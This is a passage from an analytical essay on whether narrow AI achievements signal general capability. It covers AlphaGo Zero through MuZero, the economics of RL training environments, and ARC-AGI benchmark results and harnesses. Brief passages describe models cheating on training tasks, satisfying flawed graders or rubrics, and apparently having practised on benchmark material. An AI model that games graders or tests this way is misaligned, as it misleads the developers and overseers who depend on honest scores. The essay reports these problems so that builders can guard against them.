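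Some of the improvement came from the simplification. Merging the two networks into one added around 600 points on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. DeepMind also trained an identical network on human games. That network predicted human experts' moves better than the self-taught one did, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day.

AlphaGo Zero still used some knowledge of Go, which the paper lists so that readers can see what would have to change for another game. The program had the exact rules and could use them to simulate any line of play. Its scoring method was suited to unfinished positions. Its network took a 19 × 19 grid as input, to match the board. It also made use of the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its meaning.

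### The exchange between Yudkowsky and Hanson

Yudkowsky cited the discarded Go knowledge as evidence against Hanson, and he also pointed to the speed of progress. Within about two years, Go programs went from nowhere near beating a professional to far beyond any champion, and he had lost money betting against progress that fast. He had expected rapid gains mainly from AI systems that improve themselves, but these gains came from a better and simpler design, without any self-improvement.

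Hanson's side might reply that fields less self-contained than Go depend on facts about the world that no learner, however well designed, can pick up quickly. Yudkowsky argued that if they assume this, they should write it down now and watch for evidence against it. He cared about general-looking components because they might later learn many other narrow skills.

Hanson was not persuaded, because computer science already had many simple, general tools that outperform people at particular jobs, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data, and none of them had brought human-level AI close. He saw AlphaGo Zero as being, or using, another such tool. He granted that its components looked more general than Go, but he thought the relevant comparison was with the full range of human work. In his view, only a broad set of skills would be much evidence of progress toward that range, and he expected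 a system with those skills to need a complicated combination of many tools.

Neither man thought that AlphaGo Zero was close to general capability. They disagreed about how general systems would eventually be built, and both could be partly right. Suppose a forecaster gives equal odds to the view that a few simple parts will be enough and the view that many complicated parts will be needed. If a result like AlphaGo Zero has a 0.6 chance on the first view and a 0.3 chance on the second, seeing it raises the probability of the first view from 50% to 67%. If Hanson is right that the second view, which is his, always allowed for such results in narrow fields, the 0.3 might instead be 0.5, and the probability of the first view would rise only to about 55%.

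The truth is probably nearer the lower figure, because the rules of Go are known exactly and a program can practice without limit. But forecasters should still update somewhat, because although a strong Go program was consistent with Hanson's view, that view gave no particular reason to expect the program to improve when its makers removed the human knowledge.

In Chollet's terms, the finished Go network is a skill program, and the procedure that trained it is the learner. The network could only play Go, so the limited-evidence view is correct about it. Yudkowsky's argument was about the training procedure, which might work in other domains. That procedure would score lower on Chollet's measure because it needed millions of games, but his theory doesn't rule out learning something about a learner from a skill program it produced.

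### The test that Hanson accepted

In the discussion that followed, a reader who leaned towards Hanson named two observations that would change his mind, a scientific consensus that the human brain is simple and uniform and a long-run record of AI systems gaining capability without gaining complexity. He wrote that AlphaGo Zero might belong to such a trend, but that little could be concluded from a single case. Hanson agreed that this was the kind of evidence that mattered most.

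Within two months, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, applied a slightly more generic version of the program, AlphaZero, to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). It no longer used the symmetries of the Go board, which chess and shogi lack. It kept the same settings for all three games, except that it scaled the random noise that encourages exploration to the number of legal moves. AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and the shogi program Elmo in less than two. In 100-game matches, it lost no games to Stockfish and eight to Elmo.

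Chess and shogi were a reasonable test of AlphaZero's generality because they suited its design less well than Go did. Their pieces move in different ways, some across the whole board, and many games end in draws. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, calls AlphaZero the first proof that a game program can be both general and strong. But AlphaZero was general only in a modest sense, because DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game and no single network could play all three.

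AlphaZero needed a game's rules to look ahead. Its successor, MuZero, learned its own model of how each move changes the game and planned with that. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) reports that MuZero matched superhuman play in the three board games and set a new standard on Atari video games, where planning programs had struggled.

| Program | Knowledge of the task that people supplied | Where it worked |
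|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Rules, expert games, hand-made features | Go |
| AlphaGo Zero | Rules, board layout, symmetries | Go |
| AlphaZero | Rules, board layout | Go, chess, shogi |
| MuZero | No rules for looking ahead; it learned a model | Go, chess, shogi, Atari |

Over about four years, people supplied less and less knowledge while the range of tasks grew. This is the pattern Hanson had agreed to look for, although MuZero needed an added component, a learned model, to replace the rules it was no longer given. The method also had limited use outside games. Chollet wrote in 2019 that he knew of no use for AlphaGo or AlphaZero outside board games. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) cites later work by Mandhane and others that used MuZero for rate control in video compression, which means deciding how much data to use for each part of a video.

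Nearly all of this evidence still comes from games that have a clear score and that a program can practice almost without limit. DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a war game in which players cannot see everything their opponent does, needed examples of human play to get started. So this is evidence that a method can spread across problems of one broad type, while Hanson was asking about the whole economy.

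### Language models and the argument over who was right

Language models are a better test because they are useful for many kinds of work, but the evidence from them is mixed. Their design is simple by the standards of earlier AI. One network learns to predict text, and GPT-3 was largely a bigger GPT-2. In the original debate, Hanson had expected programs that could use Cyc, a hand-built database of facts, to arrive well before programs that could use ordinary human writing, but the opposite happened. Yudkowsky later said that reality had turned out more extreme than his own position, since GPT-3 had a simpler design and generalised more widely than he had expected.

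But unlike AlphaGo Zero, which discarded human knowledge, language models absorbed a large share of everything people have written. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of the debate over whether an AI's intelligence would make a sudden, local jump (Yudkowsky's "FOOM"), counts this as some evidence for Hanson. It notes that the paper on PaLM 2, a Google language model, credited 18 people for work on data, more than for the architecture.

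The reviewer went through the debate prediction by prediction and judged that Hanson had done a little better overall. Yudkowsky was right that Cyc was a dead end, while Hanson was right that progress would depend heavily on computing power and that improvements made for one system would spread easily to others. The reviewer gave neither man the point on whether simple designs would generalise well. Yudkowsky recalled having argued in the debate that people can design cars without a special brain region for it, but the reviewer searched the transcript and could not find the passage.

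Commenters disputed the review's scoring. One gave Yudkowsky a clear win on very general designs and Hanson a clear win on the importance of computing power and large investments. Others thought the reviewer had misread what Yudkowsky meant by sharing improvements between systems. The reviewer also cited Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had described GPT-4's advances over GPT-3 as many small improvements, but a commenter thought the main difference was more computing power, plus the engineering needed to use it.

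Language models passed Hanson's test convincingly if complexity means the number of specialised parts in the program, but the result is much less clear if it includes what developers put into the training data. Some of the complexity that earlier engineers wrote into programs has moved into datasets, and the market for expert answers and RL environments suggests that developers are still adding to it.

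Hanson's test did not specify which kind of complexity to count. For judging a milestone, it is more useful to distinguish data that serves many tasks from data that serves only one. A model that learns from the whole web and then drafts contracts is good evidence for simple, general methods. The evidence is weaker if the model can draft contracts only after lawyers have written ten thousand examples for it, even though the network may be the same.

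### When a targeted solution deserves more weight

The argument that a targeted solution is limited evidence of general capability is strongest for a system like Deep Blue, where engineers supplied most of what made it good at chess. The argument weakens as the system's parts become more general, provided those parts did the difficult work. Almost all software sorts lists, so a sorting routine inside a program is not evidence of general capability. In AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, a general-purpose network and search replaced the human games and hand-made features that earlier builders had relied on. When a chatbot finishes a video game using a harness that draws its maps and tracks its position, a forecaster should find out how well the same model plays without the harness.

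A system's success is better evidence of general capability if it started with little knowledge of its task, but only if it did not make up for this with practice. AlphaGo Zero knew little about Go beyond the rules, and then played more games than anybody could in a lifetime. It could do this because a computer can play Go games quickly and the rules decide the winner. A system that learned a trade from a few dozen examples would be much stronger evidence of general capability, even if it never became the best in the world.

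The best evidence of a system's generality is how much its developers had to change for the next task. Outsiders can sometimes check this, and it requires less guessing about what a network has understood. If AlphaZero had needed a year of redesign to play chess, AlphaGo Zero would have looked much more like Deep Blue. The changes were small, so the Go result deserved more weight in December 2017 than in October. Chess is still fairly close to Go, and a harder test would use a different kind of task that the developers did not choose.

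In the earlier example, the forecaster gave a targeted solution a probability of 0.28 if general capability was not near. Suppose the team then reaches an unrelated milestone within weeks, using the same code and very little new training data. If general capability is not near, both results together are much less likely than the first alone, with a probability of perhaps 0.05, compared with 0.15 if it is near. The likelihood ratio is then 3, and the estimated probability that general capability is near rises from 20% to 43%. If the second milestone takes a new team, a new dataset and another year, the forecaster should stay close to 20%.

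## Why cheap targeted solutions may add up to broad capability

If the second milestone takes a new team and a new dataset, the forecaster learns little about how general the system is, but may learn something about how fast a company can add skills to it. On the accumulation view, that speed matters more than whether any single addition looks like a step towards general capability.

### Hanson's many tools

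Hanson's theory of intelligence makes the accumulation view easier to believe. In *Irreducible Detail*, he argued that the key to being smart is "having many not-fully-general tools". On his account, a human brain contains many powerful modules, each useful for some range of problems, and uses many of them for any one task. He argued that software also improves by gaining more and better modules, and that how a designer arranges them matters somewhat, but usually less. He compared intelligence to ecology, where general theories are useful but aren't enough to work out the details of a particular ecosystem.

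Hanson's evidence comes mostly from outside AI. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, he said that most of the value in what workers, firms and nations know lies in many specific tools, and relatively little in the most general ones. Innovation looks similar, in that the best locomotives improved mainly through small gains, with an occasional larger one. He saw no good reason to expect intelligence to be different, and suspected that people who expect it to be are thinking of a genius like John von Neumann, whose advantage seems like it must come from a few big things.

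Hanson may be right about the tools, but that doesn't explain where they come from. Bookkeeping skills are useless for plumbing, but the brain that learned them could have learned plumbing too. A commenter on the forum post *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* suggested that the closest thing to general intelligence might be a "skill acquisition module", which produces specialised modules but is not generally intelligent itself.

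Hanson held the many-tools theory, but in 2019 he still thought human-level AI was at least a century away. He had written that most ways to find or improve a module cost a software firm more than they earn. (Eric Drexler, whose work Hanson discusses in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, also pictured advanced AI as many separate services.) So the many-tools theory supports the accumulation view only if somebody has found a quick and cheap way to make tools.

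### How a laboratory adds a skill

RL environments may be that way. Suppose a laboratory notices that its model is bad at making pivot tables, which summarise data in a spreadsheet. It could fix this as follows:

1. Engineers build a copy of a spreadsheet program for the model to operate. One copy can host hundreds of practice tasks.
2. Somebody who knows the work writes the tasks. Each has an instruction, such as "show revenue by region", and a grader that compares the model's table with a correct one.
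3. The builders run the model on each task many times to set the difficulty. Training compares successful attempts with failed ones, so a model learns nothing from a task that it always passes or always fails.
4. They look for ways to cheat. A model told to fix a bug, for example, may look up a later version of the code in which a programmer has already fixed it.
5. The laboratory puts the tasks into its next training run, which reinforces whatever the model did in its successful attempts. It can keep those attempts as worked examples and use the environment again for later models.

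Barber and Denain, who gathered information from 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI, describe the third step. Several of those people wanted the model to pass a new task at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time, and including some tasks that the model always fails, because it may be able to learn them after practising on the others.

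This means the method needs a model that is already fairly capable. It also means skills can build on each other, at least within a field, because success at easier tasks brings harder ones within reach.

### Who builds environments, and what they cost

SemiAnalysis counted more than 35 companies selling training environments in January 2026. Most had fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. Older data suppliers such as Mercor and Surge, which can quickly find doctors or lawyers to write tasks, have also entered the market. Mercor bought Deeptune, an environment builder, in July (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*).

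The laboratories also make some of the tasks and environments themselves. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta assigned about 3,000 engineers to this work full-time. Mercor's experts logged about 2.5 million hours in the second quarter of 2026, equivalent to about 4,800 full-time workers.

Prices depend on the product and how difficult the tasks are:

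| Item | Reported cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of an ordinary website | About $20,000 | SemiAnalysis |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| One practice task | Mostly $200–$2,000, rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| One decent coding task, July 2026 | $5,000 or more | Kan and colleagues |
| Computing power to train on one task | About $2,400 | Mechanize, an environment builder, cited by Barber and Denain |

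Suppliers charge four or five times as much when they sell to only one laboratory. Good coding tasks have become expensive because most tasks are too easy for current models. Kan and colleagues report that Mechanize pays its software engineers over $400,000 a year and expects each to make one good task a week, or about $8,000 in salary per task.

Total spending is less certain. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, 许's Chinese account of a SemiAnalysis podcast, reports that by July 2026 the firm's analysts put the laboratories' combined budgets for such data at well over $10 billion for the year. *Feeding the machine*, a feature on the data business, gives a similar estimate from investors and insiders, but for training data of all kinds, and warns that no good statistics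 exist.

Reported revenues are lower than the estimate. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models (茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂*). Kan and colleagues put Surge and Handshake at over $1 billion a year each, and several newer firms at around $100 million. Together these come to well under $10 billion, so either the laboratories do a lot of the work in-house or the estimate is too high.

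Even $10 billion is modest by industry standards. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic alone spent nearly that much on computing in the third quarter of 2026. Adding a new skill is cheap partly because someone has already paid for the underlying model.

### Two readings of the same practice

In August 2025, Millidge compared this work to building expert systems, when engineers tried to turn specialists' knowledge into programs. Specialists now write out examples of their reasoning for models to imitate. He thought that covering every human skill this way would be enormously expensive and slow, and that the need to do it showed that models lacked the core of learning that an AGI must have. He likened a recent model to a child whose parents have prepared it from birth for one exam. The child will easily outscore an equally bright one who has never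 been to school, so the exam is a poor way to compare their aptitude.

*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a dinner at which a biologist told Patel and an AI researcher that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel thought this missed the point. He argued that employers value human workers because nobody has to build a training pipeline for every small part of their jobs, and then another for a laboratory that prepares its slides differently.

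He sees the same problem in robotics. People can learn to operate today's robots by remote control with very little practice, so he concludes that the hardware is already good enough for useful work. But companies have to collect data from a thousand homes to teach the robots to pick up dishes.

A commenter on Millidge's post offered the opposite hypothesis. Companies identify valuable skills that their models lack, build practice material for them, and add it to the next big training run. They could keep doing this until they had automated most jobs, perhaps within a decade or so, even though the models would still learn far less efficiently than people.

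The commenter also gave reasons to expect the process to speed up. Models already improve at some things they have not trained on, as Claude has at Pokémon, so each new skill may need less practice than the last. After enough varied training, a model might learn new skills from a few examples, as people do. AI is also taking over some of the programming involved and could help researchers find better methods. The commenter was unsure which hypothesis was closer to the truth but gave this one substantial weight.

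The two sides mostly agree about what the models can do, but they differ over what to count as the learner. Chollet included the developers in the system so that the system would get no credit for their knowledge. The commenter includes them too, but asks how fast the whole company learns. The commenter noted that models' mathematics had improved enormously in two years of concentrated effort, while a student takes several times as long to cover the same range. The company needs a lot of practice material, which makes it an inefficient learner but not necessarily a slow one.

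Inefficient training also matters less when a company can copy the result. Suppose it spends $500,000 teaching a model to reconcile invoices, and the model then does this for 100,000 clerks. The training costs $5 per clerk, which is less than training a person would cost. Patel accepts this argument for common tools like web browsers, and he still expects AGI within a decade or two.

In *Large Language Models Are General But Not That General*, Andrew Ng, the founder of deeplearning.ai, called the present process of improving models piecemeal and laborious, and rejected the idea that it would lead to AGI in just a few years. But he expected piecemeal improvements, together with models' limited ability to generalise, to keep progress rapid.

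### Tasks that laboratories can already automate

ARC Prize (2025), the organisation that runs Chollet's benchmark, went further. It argued that AI systems could now reliably automate any type of task, with "no new science needed", if the underlying model knows enough about the subject and the result can be checked. It cited success in mathematics, programming contests and its own puzzles. This is a significant concession because ARC Prize promotes a test designed to expose narrow skill.

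A small team can also build on somebody else's model. The company Poetiq wrote a harness in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly revised its answers. This raised the model's score on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles from 31% to 54%, but it also raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. Poetiq reported that the same harness produced similar gains with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

"Reliably" is a strong word for evidence from a few unusually tidy fields. ARC Prize also noted that collecting knowledge and building checks is expensive, specialised work. It thought that many, perhaps most, of the problems AI could in principle automate were not yet worth that cost, though it expected the cost to fall.

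### What it might cost to cover most work

The commenter wanted to know how much it would cost to train models for every major job the way they were being trained for mathematics and coding. A rough calculation at least shows which inputs matter. If paid work consists of 20,000 kinds of task, a model needs 50 environments to learn each kind, and each environment costs $10,000, the total is a million environments, or $10 billion. If each environment also teaches the model what four others would have taught it, the company needs only a fifth as many and pays $2 billion.

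Market prices can supply some of these inputs. The usual price of an environment, meaning one practice task with its grader, rose to about $2,000 around the start of 2026, and 许 reports that the best coding tasks now sell for over $10,000. The figure of 20,000 kinds of task is still a guess.

The figure of 50 may be much too low. SemiAnalysis reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks to train its V3.2 model. If coding makes up 25 of the 20,000 kinds, that is about 1,000 tasks for each kind.

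| Environments per kind of task | Total environments | Cost at $2,000 each | Cost at $10,000 each | Computing at $2,400 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (each does the work of four others) | 200,000 | $0.4 billion | $2 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 50 | 1 million | $2 billion | $10 billion | $2.4 billion |
| 1,000 | 20 million | $40 billion | $200 billion | $48 billion |

The simulated software would add relatively little to the cost. A thousand products at $300,000 each would cost $0.3 billion. A laboratory would have to pay for computing again each time it trained a new model on the whole collection, but it would buy these environments only once.

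Even the most expensive case, at about $250 billion, is small compared with the annual wages of knowledge workers, which Patel puts in the tens of trillions of dollars. Kan and colleagues quote Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who said in 2025 that existing algorithms could automate white-collar work if they had enough of the right data, and that the data was "trivially worthwhile" next to the salaries. Douglas works for a company that sells such models, but the wage comparison supports his claim that the data would be worth its cost.

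Finding enough people could be harder than finding the money. Mercor's experts and Meta's engineers together equal about 7,800 full-time workers. If each made one good environment a week, they would need two and a half years to make a million and almost 50 years to make 20 million. Many environments are easier to write than a coding task that challenges the best models, and other companies employ task writers too. Still, people probably can't make 20 million unless AI does much of the work.

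Current spending provides a check on the estimate. If the laboratories are spending over $10 billion this year, they have already spent the middle row's higher figure, and their models do not yet do most jobs. One reason is that so much of the demand has been for coding, while most other fields have had far less attention. But the shortfall is also a reason to think that 50 environments per kind of task is too few.

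The answer also depends on whether each skill costs less than the one before. Suppose a company works through the 20,000 kinds of task in batches of 1,000, and the first batch costs $0.5 billion. The whole programme costs $10 billion if every batch costs the same, $4.4 billion if each costs 10% less than the last, and $29 billion if each costs 10% more because the company does the easy work first.

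There is some evidence for each direction. AI can now produce certain environments almost by itself. SemiAnalysis describes SWE-rebench, a project that began with 450,000 code changes from GitHub. A language model wrote installation instructions for each candidate, and software kept only the candidates where at least one test failed before the change and passed after it, which left 21,336 usable tasks. Another project, SWE-smith, makes tasks by having a model put bugs into working code. For office work, Kan and colleagues say that a language model can draft a good marking scheme after seeing thousands of recordings of people doing roughly the same job.

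On the other hand, the price of a coding task that is useful for training has risen. The increase may be a poor guide to the cost of teaching a *new* skill, because laboratories are pushing coding to the level of human experts and beyond, while a model that is still poor at insurance claims can learn from much easier material. The best evidence would be how many training environments successive models needed to reach the same standard in fields they had not practised. Laboratories have this information, but outsiders mostly do not.

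### Work that only one office does

Patel disputes the estimate's assumption that jobs are collections of shared tasks. He says that people do a hundred tasks a day that require judgement and knowledge picked up on the job, and that these tasks differ between workers and from day to day. He thinks no fixed set of skills can automate even one job.

The macrophage slides show how the economics depend on the number of users. Fifty environments at only $200 each, plus the computing, would cost about $130,000. That would be a bargain if 100,000 people read slides in exactly the same way, because they could all use copies of the solution. It makes no sense for one laboratory whose method nobody else uses, where a colleague could probably explain it to a new assistant in an afternoon.

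A company could instead train the model to adapt. It might use slides from several hundred laboratories, so that the model learned to recognise macrophages in an unfamiliar style from a handful of examples. The accumulation view can extend to whole jobs only if something like this works. It would also give models some of the ability to learn on the job that Patel says they lack. He expected AI laboratories to release early versions of this ability in 2026 but thought human-level ability might take another five to ten years.

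Until then, Patel's objection seems right about entire jobs but weaker for the tasks within them. An employer can give a model the tasks that ten jobs share and keep a few people for the tasks specific to each job. That could transform the economy without meeting Patel's definition of AGI, which requires fully automating 95% of knowledge-work jobs.

### Projects that are more than their tasks

Steve Newman, who writes the blog Second Thoughts, has objected that a project takes more than completing its individual tasks. Someone also has to decide what the tasks are, keep the results consistent with each other, and notice when the plan no longer works. A worker who excels at every assigned task may still be unable to plan the work.

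Environment builders often accidentally remove the work of gathering information. Kan and colleagues discuss a task from GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, that asks a model to prepare an itinerary. In real life, most of the difficulty would be in finding the details among emails, text messages and websites. The task supplies them in over 1,000 words of instructions, and the reviewers thought that anyone who had written those instructions might as well have made the itinerary. A model could do very well on thousands of such tasks and still be a poor assistant.

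Errors also add up over a project. If a model completes each of 20 steps correctly 95% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it will finish the project correctly only 36% of the time. If it corrects half of its mistakes, the figure rises to 60%. Training a model to check its own work could therefore help more than training it on another individual step.

Another commenter on Millidge's post cited Newman to explain why automating most jobs within a decade seemed less likely than it had a year before. The commenter expected that by 2030 models would have about a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person one to three years, and an 80% chance on tasks that take one to three months, but thought even that would not be enough to replace managers.

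Builders can respond by making environments longer. Some already combine a browser, a code editor and a copy of Slack, where a simulated colleague can ask for a change halfway through the task. Barber and Denain found growing interest in this kind of work. It may well succeed, but a month-long project costs more to write and run than a pivot-table task, and a single score at the end gives the model little information about which of its many decisions was wrong. Newman's objection is therefore a reason to think the estimate is too low, but it doesn't show that the method can't work for projects.

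### Results that are hard to check

ARC Prize's second condition excludes a lot of work unless somebody can build a reliable grader for it. A program can check a sum more easily than it can check whether a manager handled a complaint well or a strategy was wise.

For much office work, builders now use rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria that a person or a language model uses to grade the result. Rubrics let models practise more kinds of work, but they reward whatever is on the list, so a report that mentions every required risk can score well and still give bad advice.

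Grading is difficult even in software, where tests can run automatically. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the tests while only some are well designed. According to 虎嗅's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on the data business, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a prominent coding benchmark, and an audit of 138 of its problems found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The same report describes labs testing whether purchased data improves their models and blacklisting suppliers whose data is messy. An environment with a bad grader can be worse than no environment, because the model learns to satisfy the grader.

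A targeted solution in mathematics that took little effort is weak evidence for the accumulation view, because checking is easy there and developers have spent years training models on it. If a few weeks' work made a model good at settling disputes between tenants and landlords, as judged months later by the people involved, that would be much better evidence that the method can spread to most other work.

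## Milestones reached first by targeted systems and later by general ones

A targeted solution can be weak evidence of general capability and still be a good sign that a general system will soon manage the same task. Forecasters can check this narrower claim more easily, by looking up how long general systems took to follow. On a well-known set of puzzles and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, they mostly took a year or less. In chess, they were still far behind 28 years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov.

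### Puzzles meant to resist preparation

Chollet released the first version of his ARC puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle usually shows three pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule. Version 2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but combines several rules or steps in each puzzle, so people need about five minutes instead of 30 seconds.

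General models were slow to make progress on version 1 of the ARC benchmark. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models only caught up in 2024, when developers trained them to reason at length before answering. That December, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored over 75%, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025), though OpenAI had trained it on some of the public puzzles.

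The gap was much shorter on version 2. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 1,455 teams in the 2025 contest scored 24%, at a computing cost of $0.20 per puzzle. That team generated many artificial puzzles, trained a fairly small model on them, and then trained the model again on the examples in each test puzzle before it answered.

Some entrants did surprisingly well with even fewer resources. The Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), a tiny fraction of a commercial model's. It drafts an answer and then revises it up to 16 times. It scored 45% on version 1 and 8% on version 2. CompressARC, which has only 76,000 parameters, starts each puzzle untrained and learns from that puzzle alone. It solved 20% of version 1. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network that scored 44% on the public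 puzzles after 90 minutes of training on one graphics card.

These networks can only solve grid puzzles, so they are about as targeted as Deep Blue. But general models passed the winning score of 24% within weeks of the contest's close. By early December 2025, ARC Prize had verified a score of 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 at $2.20 per puzzle, eleven times the cost of the winning entry.

Chollet and colleagues thought that high scores on these two versions of ARC-AGI now mainly required engineering, while reaching them efficiently required new ideas. They seem to have been right about the engineering. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on version 2 in this year's contest. Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%, using an offline system. He also won the competition's first Grand Prize, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle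 Test* (2026).

### Harnesses that stay one step ahead

Poetiq's harness, which raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on version 2 of ARC to 54%, is partly targeted and partly general. It has the model write a program for each puzzle, runs the program, corrects its errors, and combines the results of several attempts. When an observer objected that the method might not work outside ARC, Poetiq replied that the solver was specialised but that the larger system behind it was for general use.

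This harness's lead did not last long. In the same month that ARC Prize announced Poetiq's 54%, OpenAI released GPT-5.2 and reported 54.2% for its Pro version without such a harness. Poetiq then applied its method to GPT-5.2 and reached 75% on the public puzzles for under $8 per puzzle.

It is probably common for a targeted system to reach a milestone first and a general one to reach it later. A harness builder starts with the best model available and adds something to it, so the model with the harness will nearly always reach a given score before a model without one. The gap is the time it takes for new models to improve by as much as the harness improved the old one. When models are improving quickly, forecasters should expect a short gap, even if the developers of the next model learned nothing from the harness.

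### Signs that the models had practised

ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on puzzles presented as grids of numbers, with a prompt that did not mention ARC or which colours the numbers stood for. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, which are the colours ARC uses. ARC Prize concluded that the model's training data must have contained a lot of ARC material, though it could not tell whether Google had put it there on purpose.

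Private test puzzles offer less protection against this than they used to. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a simple method in which a developer asks a model to invent puzzles in the same style, has it solve them, checks the answers automatically, trains it on the reasoning that worked, and repeats. After millions of such puzzles, few of the private ones will differ much from ones the model has practised.

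The "general" models that overtook the contest entries on version 2 may have been somewhat targeted themselves. This matters a great deal to anyone who treats the short gap as evidence that the models would have managed without practice, though not to someone who only wants to know when a commercial model will do the task. A famous targeted solution also draws laboratories' attention to the task, which makes it more likely that the next general model will have trained on something similar.

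### Games without instructions

Version 3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Players receive no instructions and must discover the controls, the rules and the goal. ARC Prize published 25 relatively easy games as a demonstration. It tests commercial models on 55 harder ones, which it calls semi-private because the companies' servers receive them during testing.

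The score for each level is the number of actions a typical successful person needs to finish it, divided by the number the AI needs, squared. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25% for the level. An AI that takes five times as many gets 4%, and ARC Prize stops the attempt at about that point. The best commercial model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Squaring makes progress look more sudden than it is, since a model can go from failing levels to finishing them inefficiently while gaining only a few points.

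Before the launch, ARC Prize had researchers build harnesses using three of the games, then tested the harnesses on public games the researchers had not seen. One harness, from Duke University, let the model run Python code to search the record of its own moves. With this harness, Opus 4.6's score on a variant of the game TR87 rose from zero to 97.1%. On another game, BP35, Opus 4.6 scored zero with or without the harness.

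The harness carried over to TR87 but failed on BP35, and neither was among the three games the researchers had worked with. The evidence on unseen games is therefore mixed, though ARC Prize cites these results as clear evidence that gains from such harnesses do not carry over to them. The TR87 result also showed that the model could read the grids and operate the controls when it had a good way to look up what had already happened.

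That turned out to be a useful clue. The same paper predicted that the most general ideas from harness research would end up inside the companies' own systems. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason in steps, had begun as an outside addition to GPT-3 and later became the basis of OpenAI's o1. On version 3, general models went from almost nothing to nearly full marks within six months:

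| 2026 | System | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6, official harness | Semi-private | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol, official harness | Semi-private | 7.8% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol, two extra settings | Public | 38.3% |
| July | Schema, a custom harness | Public | 99% |
| August | NVIDIA's AVO harness with Claude Opus 5 | Public | 100% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | Semi-private | 62.7% |
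| September | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's adapter | Semi-private | 99.9% |

Early scores on ARC-AGI-3 gave little sign of the progress that followed. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for the two models, which were released after the benchmark's March launch. A forecaster who extrapolated from the early official scores alone would have expected very slow progress.

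Forecasters should somewhat discount the two perfect or nearly perfect harness scores. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness, Schema, that has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use the program to plan its moves. When a game went badly, the team reran it with another model or setting and kept the better score. NVIDIA (2026) used an agent it had built to speed up code for graphics chips, and changed only the tools and the evaluation. Both teams used the public games, on which ARC Prize's own demonstration harness scores 100% by replaying human moves.

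Still, the NVIDIA result is better evidence of generality than a perfect score usually is, because an agent built to write fast code went on to win at puzzle games without a redesign. AlphaZero passed a similar test when it moved from Go to chess.

### Why Astra has two scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains how the harnesses differ. The standard one gives every company's model the same plain interface, and between moves the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. OpenAI's adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning and, when the record gets too long, summarises the earlier part, a process called *compaction*.

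That summer, OpenAI had looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol could solve open problems in mathematics but not simple games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and enabled compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

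For Astra, memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. The model scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", but 62.7% with the standard harness and maximum effort. The best run with the adapter also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the standard harness.

Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had used different harnesses. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, compared with Sol's 7.8%. The harness cannot explain this improvement, which is still very large for about two months.

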